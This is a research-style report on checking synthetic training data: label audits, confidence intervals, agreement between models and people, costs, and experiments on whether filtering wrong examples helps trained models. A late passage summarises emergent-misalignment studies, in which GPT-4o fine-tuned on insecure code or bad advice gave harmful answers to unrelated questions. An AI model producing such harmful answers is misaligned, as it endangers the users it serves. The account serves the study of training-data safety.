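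Some of the corrections were also open to interpretation. One question was about a technique in which a small model drafts text and a larger model accepts or rejects each token. The task was to give the share of tokens that would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 100%, because hardware introduces tiny rounding differences. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, but the original answer can be correct in practice.

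The models' higher scores are weaker evidence for the corrections than they seem. Models tended to fail questions with wrong official answers, so correcting them was likely to raise the models' scores. Models had also helped to identify suspicious questions. The main support for the revised answers is that experts made the final decisions after two teams had worked on the repairs independently.

### Questions without an agreed answer

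People often disagree about how to read a sentence or which research idea is better. If their disagreement reflects different reasonable views, several people can provide information that several similar models cannot.

Kohli compared models with people on the language tasks where 100 people had labelled every item. The table gives the effective votes from ten people and from the panel of nine models, whose shared errors left it little better than its best member. The correlations between people come from the same formula as the effective votes.

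| Task | Error correlation between people | Error correlation between models | Effective votes from ten people | Effective votes from nine models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.08 | 0.39 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 0.12 | 0.35 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.16 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

By the same formula, three people would provide 2.3 to 2.6 effective votes on these tasks, about as many as all nine models combined, so a small group of human annotators is more valuable than its number of votes suggests.

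The figures for people are estimates, though. For each item, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 available, which simulates a new group of ten people each time. A fixed team trained on the same guidelines might share more mistakes. The gold label was also the most common of the same 100 labels, so the comparison treats the most common human answer as correct by definition.

Low agreement between models and people can also be a sign of a vague category. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studies how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Overall, two model judges each reached a kappa of 0.67 with 320 human labels. Their kappas were only 0.52 and 0.40 on the category that recorded the outcome for the disputed claim. The two human annotators agreed with each other least on that same category. A better judge model may not help much if people can't apply the category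 consistently.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the ability to choose between two research proposals, which is difficult even for specialists. Experienced AI safety researchers chose the proposal they preferred in each pair, discussed their disagreements, and could then revise their scores. The benchmark kept only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Guessing would give 50%, so these figures correspond to a kappa of about 0.20 for the model and 0.54 for a person. With only 92 pairs, the model's true rate could be from about 49% to 70%, so this test alone doesn't establish that it was better than guessing.

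The 77% also covers only pairs the researchers felt confident about, and they would probably agree less often on the rest. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. More time might have improved both results.

The labels in *TASTE* record which proposal researchers preferred, not which would have produced better research, so a model that disagreed with them could be right. When training data concerns this kind of judgement, it makes sense to record how the experts' votes split instead of presenting the majority view as fact. If seven out of ten traders prefer one action, for example, the dataset can keep the 7–3 split. A developer can then train the model to express similar uncertainty, or leave the question out.

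### How to read an audit

After a committee approves a dataset, developers usually have people check a random sample. Experts agreed with 29 of the 30 labels they audited in the trading dataset, which Pan and Liew take as a sign that the committee can approximate expert verification at scale. But an audit this small is compatible with a true accuracy between about 83% and 99.9%.

These limits form a 95% confidence interval. If the true accuracy were 83%, a random sample of 30 would contain 29 or more correct labels about 2.5% of the time. If it were 99.9%, the sample would contain at least one error about 3% of the time. A dataset with one wrong label in ten would still show at most one error in such an audit about 18% of the time.

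The audit also provides little evidence of how much the committee improved the labels. If GPT-4o's original labels were already 95% accurate, 29 correct labels out of 30 would be unsurprising even without a committee. To measure the improvement, experts would have to audit a sample of the original labels as well.

| Items audited | Errors found | Error rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
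| 30 | 1 | 0.1% to 17% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 400 | 12 | 1.6% to 5.2% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.0% to 4.3% |

The second row is the result for SynthAVE's 100 unanimous labels. If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors among them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 2.5% when p is 3.6%. The limit of about 3% mentioned earlier uses a 5% probability instead.

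The sample size needed for an audit hardly depends on the size of the dataset, unless the sample covers a large part of it. To estimate an error rate of about 3% to within one percentage point, a developer needs roughly 1,100 random items, whether the dataset contains 50,000 examples or 50 million.

An audit that samples some groups more heavily than others also needs weighting. Scarinci and colleagues deliberately checked more of the labels on which the verdicts had been divided:

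| Committee's verdicts | Share of accepted labels | Share of the audit | Labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 40.8% | 25% | 0 of 100 |
| Divided | 59.2% | 75% | 12 of 300 (4.0%) |

The raw error rate is 12 in 400, or 3.0%, but this is too high because the sample overrepresents divided verdicts. The weighted rate is 0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4.0%, or about 2.4%. Accepted labels make up 88.9% of the dataset, which gives the overall error rate of 2.1% mentioned earlier.

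This estimate depends on favourable assumptions. The expert was unsure about six labels, which Scarinci and colleagues counted as correct. Counting them as errors would raise the estimated error rate for the dataset from 2.1% to 3.0%. They also calculated their confidence interval as if the error rate among unanimous labels were exactly zero. If 3.6% of those labels were wrong, the overall estimate would rise by 1.3 percentage points.

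The estimate also assumes that the one expert who reviewed the 1,416 contested labels was right about all of them. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, two experts working separately agreed on only 75.7% of contested items. The product task may well be clearer, but if the SynthAVE expert was wrong on even 10% of the contested labels, the dataset would contain about 142 more errors and its error rate would rise by 1.1 percentage points. A second opinion on a sample of these labels would therefore have been more useful than another check of the unanimous ones.

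Scarinci and colleagues had a second annotator relabel the 400 audited items. The first annotator, who had seen the committee's answers, overturned 12 labels. The second, who hadn't seen them, overturned 5. The paper reports that the two annotators agreed on 395 of the 400 items, but if those counts are right, they disagreed on at least 7 items and so agreed on at most 393. The 395 may be the number of committee labels that the second annotator accepted.

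Agreement between reviewers can also be misleading when errors are rare. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when AI agents should ask before acting, two reviewers checked 200 actions and agreed on 95.5% of them. One marked 197 as correct and 3 as uncertain, while the other marked 192 as correct and 8 as incorrect. Their kappa was only 0.17, and the counts imply that they shared doubts about only two actions. They interpreted "correct" differently when an agent chose a safer action than the expected one. *DelegationBench* therefore doesn't use correctness as a validated measure.

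### Cost, speed and hidden use of models

Models are much cheaper than people for the first round of checking. Nahum and colleagues paid $572 for 1,200 crowd labels, including two small pilots, or about $1.43 for three labels on an item. Running GPT-4 cost about $4.50 per prompt and PaLM 2 about $0.15. If these prices cover the 640 test items, the committee's eight verdicts cost about 3 cents per item, roughly a fiftieth of the price of three crowd labels. Nahum and colleagues estimate that models are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper, which fits a single verdict from a cheap model better than the whole committee.

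The models took about eight minutes per prompt. Crowd workers returned each batch within hours, but the researchers had to check and reassign tasks over about five rounds. The $572 doesn't include the considerable time this took.

Having people audit the results can cost more than the model calls. Crowd workers spent about three minutes on each task that passed review. At that speed, a student earning 16 euros an hour would label 20 items an hour, at 0.80 euros each. A 400-item audit would take 20 hours and cost 320 euros, more than the $290.50 that Scarinci and colleagues spent on all of their model calls. Specialists would cost more. This is no reason to skip the audit, but a developer who budgets only for the model calls will underestimate the cost of a verified dataset.

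Human labels may also contain model output. Nahum and colleagues cite evidence that crowd workers widely use language models for writing tasks, so the researchers disabled right-clicking and the keyboard shortcut for copying. They also required an explanation for every label and rejected explanations that were obviously pasted from the task. These measures make cheating less convenient, but a worker could still photograph the screen or type the question into a chatbot.

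If annotators rely on models, their labels will tend to share the committee's mistakes. The two will then agree more often, which a developer may take as evidence that both are right. Developers can check for this by including questions that experts have settled but common models answer wrongly. Annotators who repeatedly choose the models' wrong answers may be copying them, although some of those answers will also seem right to people working without a model. For a small audit, supervising the annotators is probably safer.

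### Testing whether models can replace people

A model may be good enough to replace people for one type of label but not for another, even on the same text. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, a paper for a 2027 conference, tested this separately for each type. They wanted to label 17,930 messages from a trial in which a chatbot helped young adults reflect on their careers. There were 12 fields to fill in, such as whether the chatbot gave advice and how certain a participant sounded. The test worked as follows:

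1. Two people coded 40 messages, compared their results and clarified the instructions.
2. They independently coded 200 new messages, half from the chatbot and half from participants.
3. For most fields, the messages on which both people agreed became the answer key. For certainty, the key was the average of their ratings.
4. Four models coded the messages without seeing the key, apart from a few that served as examples in the prompt.
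5. A model qualified for a field if its agreement with the key was no more than 0.05 below the agreement between the two people. Nepal and colleagues fixed this rule before looking at any scores.

A mid-priced model, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, qualified for ten fields. It failed on two others: whether the chatbot had challenged the participant and whether the participant had expressed an insight. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5 for those.

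| Field | Kappa between two people | Kappa between the chosen model and the key |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or reassurance | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Advice | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Insight | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Challenge | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The models had an easier test than the people, because the answer key left out the messages on which the people had disagreed. For praise, the two people agreed on about 86% of messages, and the model matched nearly all of those. On the remaining 14%, one person answered yes and the other no, so the model must have agreed with exactly one of them. Across all messages, it agreed with a typical person about 91% of the time. The model would therefore still have passed a fair test for praise, but by a much smaller margin than you would expect from the kappas.

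The result for the "challenge" label is far less certain. The published agreement figures imply that both people saw a challenge in only two or three of the 100 chatbot messages, so one more mistake could have changed the model's kappa greatly. For rare labels, a developer should first search for likely examples and add them to the test so it has enough positive cases. Each added group then needs weighting, as in the SynthAVE audit.

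Nepal and colleagues also had both models label the whole collection. The kappa between the two models ranged from 0.64 to 0.89 on the ten fields for which both had qualified. This shows that the choice of model made little difference on those fields, but models can make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't replace a human check.

With three or more annotators, a developer can test a model on every item, including disputed ones. The developer leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that person each match the remaining annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror developed a statistical version of this in 2025, which they call the alternative annotator test. It measures only whether the model labels as people do, so it is most useful when the people are good at the task.

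For the trading dataset, a developer could separately test the models on whether a question gives enough information, whether its description of an indicator is correct, and which action is most prudent. Models might qualify to check the description, which they can compare with a textbook, while people continue to judge prudence. The developer would need to repeat the tests after changing the generator, the verifiers or the kind of question, because any of these changes could affect how often the models are wrong.

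## Whether checking the data improves the trained model

A committee can make a dataset more accurate without improving the model trained on it. The errors it removes may have done little harm, and some of the good examples it discards may have been useful. To find out whether checking helps, developers have to train models on checked and unchecked data and compare them. Researchers have done this several times, and their results conflict.

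### How good a verifier needs to be

A model that trains on generated data can end up worse than the generator, a problem researchers call model collapse. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) studied whether filtering the data can prevent this even if the verifier makes mistakes.

They first analysed a simple classifier that learns to separate two equally common categories. A generator supplies the labels, and a share p of them is wrong. The verifier keeps a share φ of the right labels and a share ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, the classifier learns the task perfectly if

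p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If p is above this limit, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the truth. Correct labels that pass the check make up (1 − p)φ of the original data, and wrong labels that pass make up pψ. The inequality only requires the first amount to be larger, so the classifier succeeds whenever most of the labels the verifier keeps are right.

With no verifier, the generator can be wrong up to 50% of the time. The verifier in the earlier examples, which keeps 95% of right items and 20% of wrong ones, would raise that limit to 83%. Jain and colleagues' four-vote veto, which missed more than two thirds of the bad feedback, would raise it only to 58%.

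That last figure weakens the case for checking ordinary datasets. Scarinci and colleagues' generator got only about 7% of its labels wrong, so in this idealised setting a model would learn perfectly without any check. Checking may still help real developers, because they have limited data and their generators' errors follow patterns. The theory explains how a filter can make very bad data usable, but it doesn't establish whether filtering improves data that is mostly right.

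Feng and colleagues then tested the idea on a generator that was usually wrong. They trained a small network on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, and only 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the correct value. When they trained new models on this network's answers, even 10 million unfiltered examples produced a model worse than the generator. When a perfect verifier filtered the answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

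They also tried verifiers that kept every right answer and a fixed share of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model outperformed the generator once the verifier rejected a little under half of the wrong answers. The formula gives a threshold of about three quarters, but that is for learning the task perfectly, which is harder than outperforming the generator.

Feng and colleagues' second experiment shows how hard it is to guess which verifier will help. They trained Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then used it to summarise all of them. Models trained on the generated summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones did better than the generator. To select summaries without using the professional ones, they kept those that were most predictable to a model. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but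 selecting with it worked no better than selecting at random, while using Llama-2 to select from its own summaries did help.

This doesn't contradict the evidence that models check their own work badly, because neither model judged whether a summary was accurate. Choosing predictable text probably favours examples that are easy to learn from. The new model also trained on articles that the generator had not.

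In both experiments, the limit calculated from φ and ψ tracked how well the trained models did. A developer can estimate φ and ψ from a small labelled sample before training, and these estimates are a better guide than the verifier's general ability.

### Comparisons that found little or no benefit

*Open Thoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build training data for reasoning. In one set, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers to mathematics questions. The researchers applied various filters, drew 31,600 examples from what each filter kept, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science, and on the three mathematics tests alone.

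| Filter | Training examples | All eight tests | Mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63,200 | 41.9 | 65.6 |
| Random selection | 31,600 | 41.6 | 64.8 |
| Shortest answers | 31,600 | 41.1 | 63.7 |
| Verification by a GPT model | 31,600 | 40.0 | 61.4 |

Training on verified data scored 1.6 points lower than training on randomly chosen data. The gap is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably not pure chance, though when several filters are tested, one could easily do badly by luck. Verification failed to help even though discarding half the data did little harm, since doubling the data raised the average by only 0.3 points.

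For programming and science, some filters did slightly better than random selection, but none beat the unfiltered data by enough to justify discarding examples, so Guha and colleagues dropped the filtering step. The choice of questions mattered far more. Models trained on the best and worst sources of programming questions differed by 17.2 points on average.

The experiment tested one verifier, not a committee, and Guha and colleagues do not report how often its verdicts were right. A better check might have produced a better model, but even a perfect check would have helped little if the wrong answers did little harm in training.

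Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested this directly by training some models only on solutions with right final answers and others only on solutions with wrong ones. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and a program sorted them into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. The table gives the models' average accuracy on five mathematics tests after training with the standard method.

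| Model | Before training | Trained on right answers | Trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across these models and two training methods, training on wrong answers gave 97.7% of the accuracy of training on right ones. The wrong-answer set had a slight advantage because it was 16% larger. It probably also contained more traces for hard problems, since generators get those wrong most often. Still, neither difference seems large enough to hide serious harm from the errors.

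*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-4B-Thinking to reason more briefly. It compares training on all 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that reached the right answer.

| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| 421 correct traces | 43.3% | 33.3% |

This is weak evidence against checking. The unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and there was no control set of 421 randomly chosen traces. Each contest also has only 30 problems, so the gaps amount to two problems on one and six on the other. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, the model trained on all 1,000 traces scores 59.4% on AIME and 32.7% on HMMT. The HMMT score changed by about 20 points between two measurements of the same method, as much as the apparent benefit of leaving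 the wrong traces in.

### Comparisons in which wrong examples did harm

Other researchers found that wrong solutions in the training data greatly reduced accuracy. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Gemma-3 4B on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. When half of the solutions led to a wrong answer, accuracy across six test sets fell from 32.6% to 20.6% for short explanations and from 42.0% to 29.2% for longer ones.

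They also measured how many adjustable parameters the model needed to reach a set accuracy on its training problems. For the longer explanations, the number rose from about 2 million to 257 million when half the solutions were wrong. They interpret this to mean that correct solutions follow a consistent pattern that a model can learn with few adjustable parameters, while wrong ones contradict it.

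Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found mixed results in *Shape of Thought*. They trained small models on right and wrong traces from Gemma-2-27B and, where these existed, on solutions written by people. On grade-school problems, Gemma-2-2B scored 40% after training on wrong traces, 38% after right ones and 29% after human solutions. The human solutions were correct but less like the text the model would write, which may have made them harder to learn from. Rewording them with a model improved the results.

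The wrong traces did much worse on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target.

| Model | Trained on wrong traces | Trained on right traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18% | 34% |

Chandra and colleagues also tested traces that were wrong throughout, rather than only in the final answer. They asked a model to write solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in varying proportions with traces that reached the right answer. They then tested Gemma-2-2B on 500 competition problems.

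| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Right-answer traces only | 23% |
| 25% thoroughly flawed | 18% |
| 50% thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| 75% thoroughly flawed | 12% |
| 100% thoroughly flawed | 8% |
| Ordinary wrong-answer traces only | 19% |

Training on only ordinary wrong traces worked about as well as training on a dataset in which a quarter of the traces were nonsense. The model scored 12% before training, and training it on only nonsense lowered that score. The scores after training are the best from each run, so they are all somewhat high.

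Bad training data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley, Tan and colleagues named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; an account appeared in *Nature* in 2026). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to programming. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on plausible but bad medical, financial and sports advice and got harmful answers up to 40% of the time.

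Emergent misalignment seems to require a fairly high share of bad data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI mixed correct and incorrect advice and saw the effect once 25% to 75% of the examples were incorrect, depending on the subject. A generator's scattered, unintended mistakes would usually fall well below that. They are also less likely to suggest bad intent, which appears to matter. When the requests in Betley and colleagues' data said the insecure code was for a security class, the model did not become misaligned. A developer who generates medical or financial advice still has reason to check for a common, harmful pattern, such as advice that consistently plays down risk.

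### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is that the wrong examples are mostly correct. Yu and colleagues show a typical case, a long product of fractions in which nearly everything cancels. Both the right and the wrong trace use the correct pattern, with the terms written out and cancelled correctly. The wrong one starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and ends with 503/2 instead of 502. A model that imitates it still learns how to solve such problems.

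The final answer is also an unreliable guide to the quality of the reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten traces with wrong answers and ten with right answers from Gemma-2-27B. Six of the wrong-answer traces had only minor faults, while four of the right-answer traces were fundamentally flawed. Sorting traces by their answers therefore separates good reasoning from bad only roughly, and a model trained on one group may learn much the same things as a model trained on the other.

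The length of each training example also matters. The traces in Yu and colleagues' main experiment averaged 1,337 tokens, so a single mistake leaves most of the text correct, as the K2 Team argued in defence of its unchecked data. But if a label is one letter and that letter is wrong, the model learns only the error from that example. The small classifiers that Nahum and colleagues trained learned from labels alone, and they improved when the researchers removed or reversed suspicious labels.

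Errors also do more harm when they are consistent. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on wrong solutions to a set of problems and then tested on the same problems. Its accuracy rose from about 13% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% of the model trained on right solutions. It had not simply memorised the wrong answers, perhaps because the generator had made different mistakes in different attempts. The model would have been more likely to learn a false claim if every attempt had contained it.

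Committees are good at removing scattered errors, but these seem to do the least harm in long traces. They are less able to remove misconceptions that the verifiers share with the generator, which a student model can learn as if they were rules.

Another possibility is that the student already knows the material and only has to learn how to use it. Yu and colleagues found 444 problems that Qwen3-8B-Base already solved in at least seven of eight attempts. Training on many solutions to these problems improved the model's test scores about as much as training on 3,000 random ones. The model can't have learned many new facts from problems it could already solve, so most of the benefit probably came from learning to work through a problem at length.

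Countdown fits this explanation, because the untrained models could solve almost none of the puzzles and correct traces helped much more than wrong ones. A model that has to learn unfamiliar material, such as new medical guidelines, may also depend more on correct examples. This is still a conjecture. When Yu and colleagues trained on science questions instead of mathematics, right and wrong traces again gave similar results, though their models may have already known much of the science.

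### Hard problems and strict filters

A filter can also lose its benefit by removing difficult examples. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2025) divided a set of mathematics traces by difficulty and compared correct traces with a mixture of correct and incorrect ones.

| Test | Easy data: correct only | Easy data: mixed | Hard data: correct only | Hard data: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 40.2% | 45.6% | 47.3% |
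| AIME 2025 | 31.3% | 30.6% | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.8% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 26.9% |

In all three tests, models trained on correct traces did better when the training problems were easy, and models trained on mixed traces did better when the problems were hard. But most of the gaps are tiny. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so mixed data's advantage on AIME 2024 is half a problem, and only the 4.8-point gap for easy data looks substantial. Even so, Su and colleagues kept all the traces for their final model because 88% of their data was hard.

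They suggest that wrong examples help a model to tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the training data didn't mark which traces were wrong, and the model learned to imitate all of them. A simpler explanation is that wrong traces on hard problems contain long stretches of useful work, while those on easy problems contain little that the model can't already do. The small differences may also be noise.

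Difficulty could also explain part of Fan and colleagues' result. Their filter disproportionately removed long, exploratory traces on hard problems, so the 421 correct traces it kept were less varied than the full set, as well as fewer in number.

The best evidence on how strict a filter should be comes from programming. Gureja and colleagues, whose filter removed many hard problems, also measured how filtering affected the trained model. Each version of their training set contained 70,000 generated solutions that had passed a particular check, and the same amount of public code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times on each version and averaged the share of test problems it solved on the first attempt.

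Better tests improved the trained model. In the basic version, a model wrote tests after seeing only the problem. The trained model's score rose by 3 points when the test-writing model also saw a candidate solution and the first set of tests, and was asked to look for missed cases. Asking for tests that at least one of several candidate solutions would fail added another point.

Adding more tests of the same quality was less useful. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The drop probably happened because the stricter requirement removed hard problems and unusual but valid solutions. A shortage of data can't explain it, since every training set was the same size.

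Gureja and colleagues then loosened the filter, either by accepting solutions that passed only 70% of their tests or by having a model judge the solutions. Either change improved results by 2 to 4 points. The lower threshold helped only when the tests were thorough. With the basic tests, it made the trained model worse, because a solution could pass most of them and still be badly wrong.

Correctness still matters in programming. With the same mix of problems in both sets, models trained on solutions that passed the tests scored 3 points higher than models trained on solutions that failed. This gap probably understates the value of correct code, since about half of the failed solutions in the earlier audit passed human-written tests. Committees should improve the evidence behind each verdict before requiring more votes, because a unanimity rule based on weak verdicts may discard more useful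 training material than it protects.

### What the trading results leave open

Pan and Liew's trading model scored 82.38% on their 210 test questions, compared with 70.95% for a baseline trained on simpler data. The baseline lacked the committee's verification, the structured reasoning traces, and the augmentation (the reordered options and varied indicator settings), so the comparison measures their combined effect, not the committee's alone.

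The version without augmentation, mentioned earlier, narrows this down a little.

| Training data | Accuracy | Questions right, out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline without verification, structured traces or augmentation | 70.95% | 149 |
| Full recipe without augmentation | 76.7% | 161 |
| Full recipe | 82.38% | 173 |

Augmentation seems to account for about 12 of the 24 extra correct answers. The structured traces and the committee together would account for the other 12, but a difference of that size on 210 questions could be chance. The traces alone might explain all 12, since models can improve a lot from training on traces even when the answers are wrong.

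The committee could also make only a limited difference, because at least 81% of the questions went through with no change from its two-to-one votes or from the experts. Where experts rewrote a question, the committee's benefit can't be separated from theirs. The same committee also checked the test labels, which favours a model trained on its verdicts.

### A comparison that would isolate the committee

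A developer can measure the committee's effect by training copies of the same model on versions of the dataset that differ only in how the committee's verdicts are used.

| Version | Contents | Compare with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All of GPT-4o's questions and labels | – | – |
| Relabelled | The same questions, with labels changed by majority vote | Original | The effect of the committee's corrections |
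| Expert-corrected | The relabelled set, with experts revising the disputed questions | Relabelled | The effect of the experts |
| Filtered | Only questions on which the committee confirmed GPT-4o's label | Random cut | The effect of discarding doubtful questions |
| Random cut | The same number of original questions, chosen at random | Original | The effect of having less data |

Everything else should stay the same, including the model that writes the traces, its instructions, the augmentation and the number of training steps. If the committee changes a label, the old trace supports the wrong option, so GPT-4o would have to write a new one in the same format. The comparison also needs a second random subset that matches the filtered set in difficulty, to show whether any drop in performance comes from having fewer hard questions.

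Each version needs several training runs, because two runs on identical data can give different scores. The test questions need independent expert labels, for the reasons given earlier. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions, the test would need about 870 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With 210 questions, it could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. That is slightly larger than the gap in Pan and Liew's study, which reflects both the committee and the structured traces.

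A developer could first run a cheaper experiment that doesn't need a committee. The developer takes examples that experts have already confirmed, makes 5%, 10% or 25% of the labels wrong in separate copies, and trains a model on each copy. The wrong labels should resemble the generator's real mistakes, and each should have a trace that leads to it. If accuracy hardly falls at 10%, removing a similar share of errors from the real data is unlikely to raise it much, and the money may be better spent on harder questions or better traces. If accuracy falls sharply, the developer can estimate how many errors a committee would have to remove to justify its cost.
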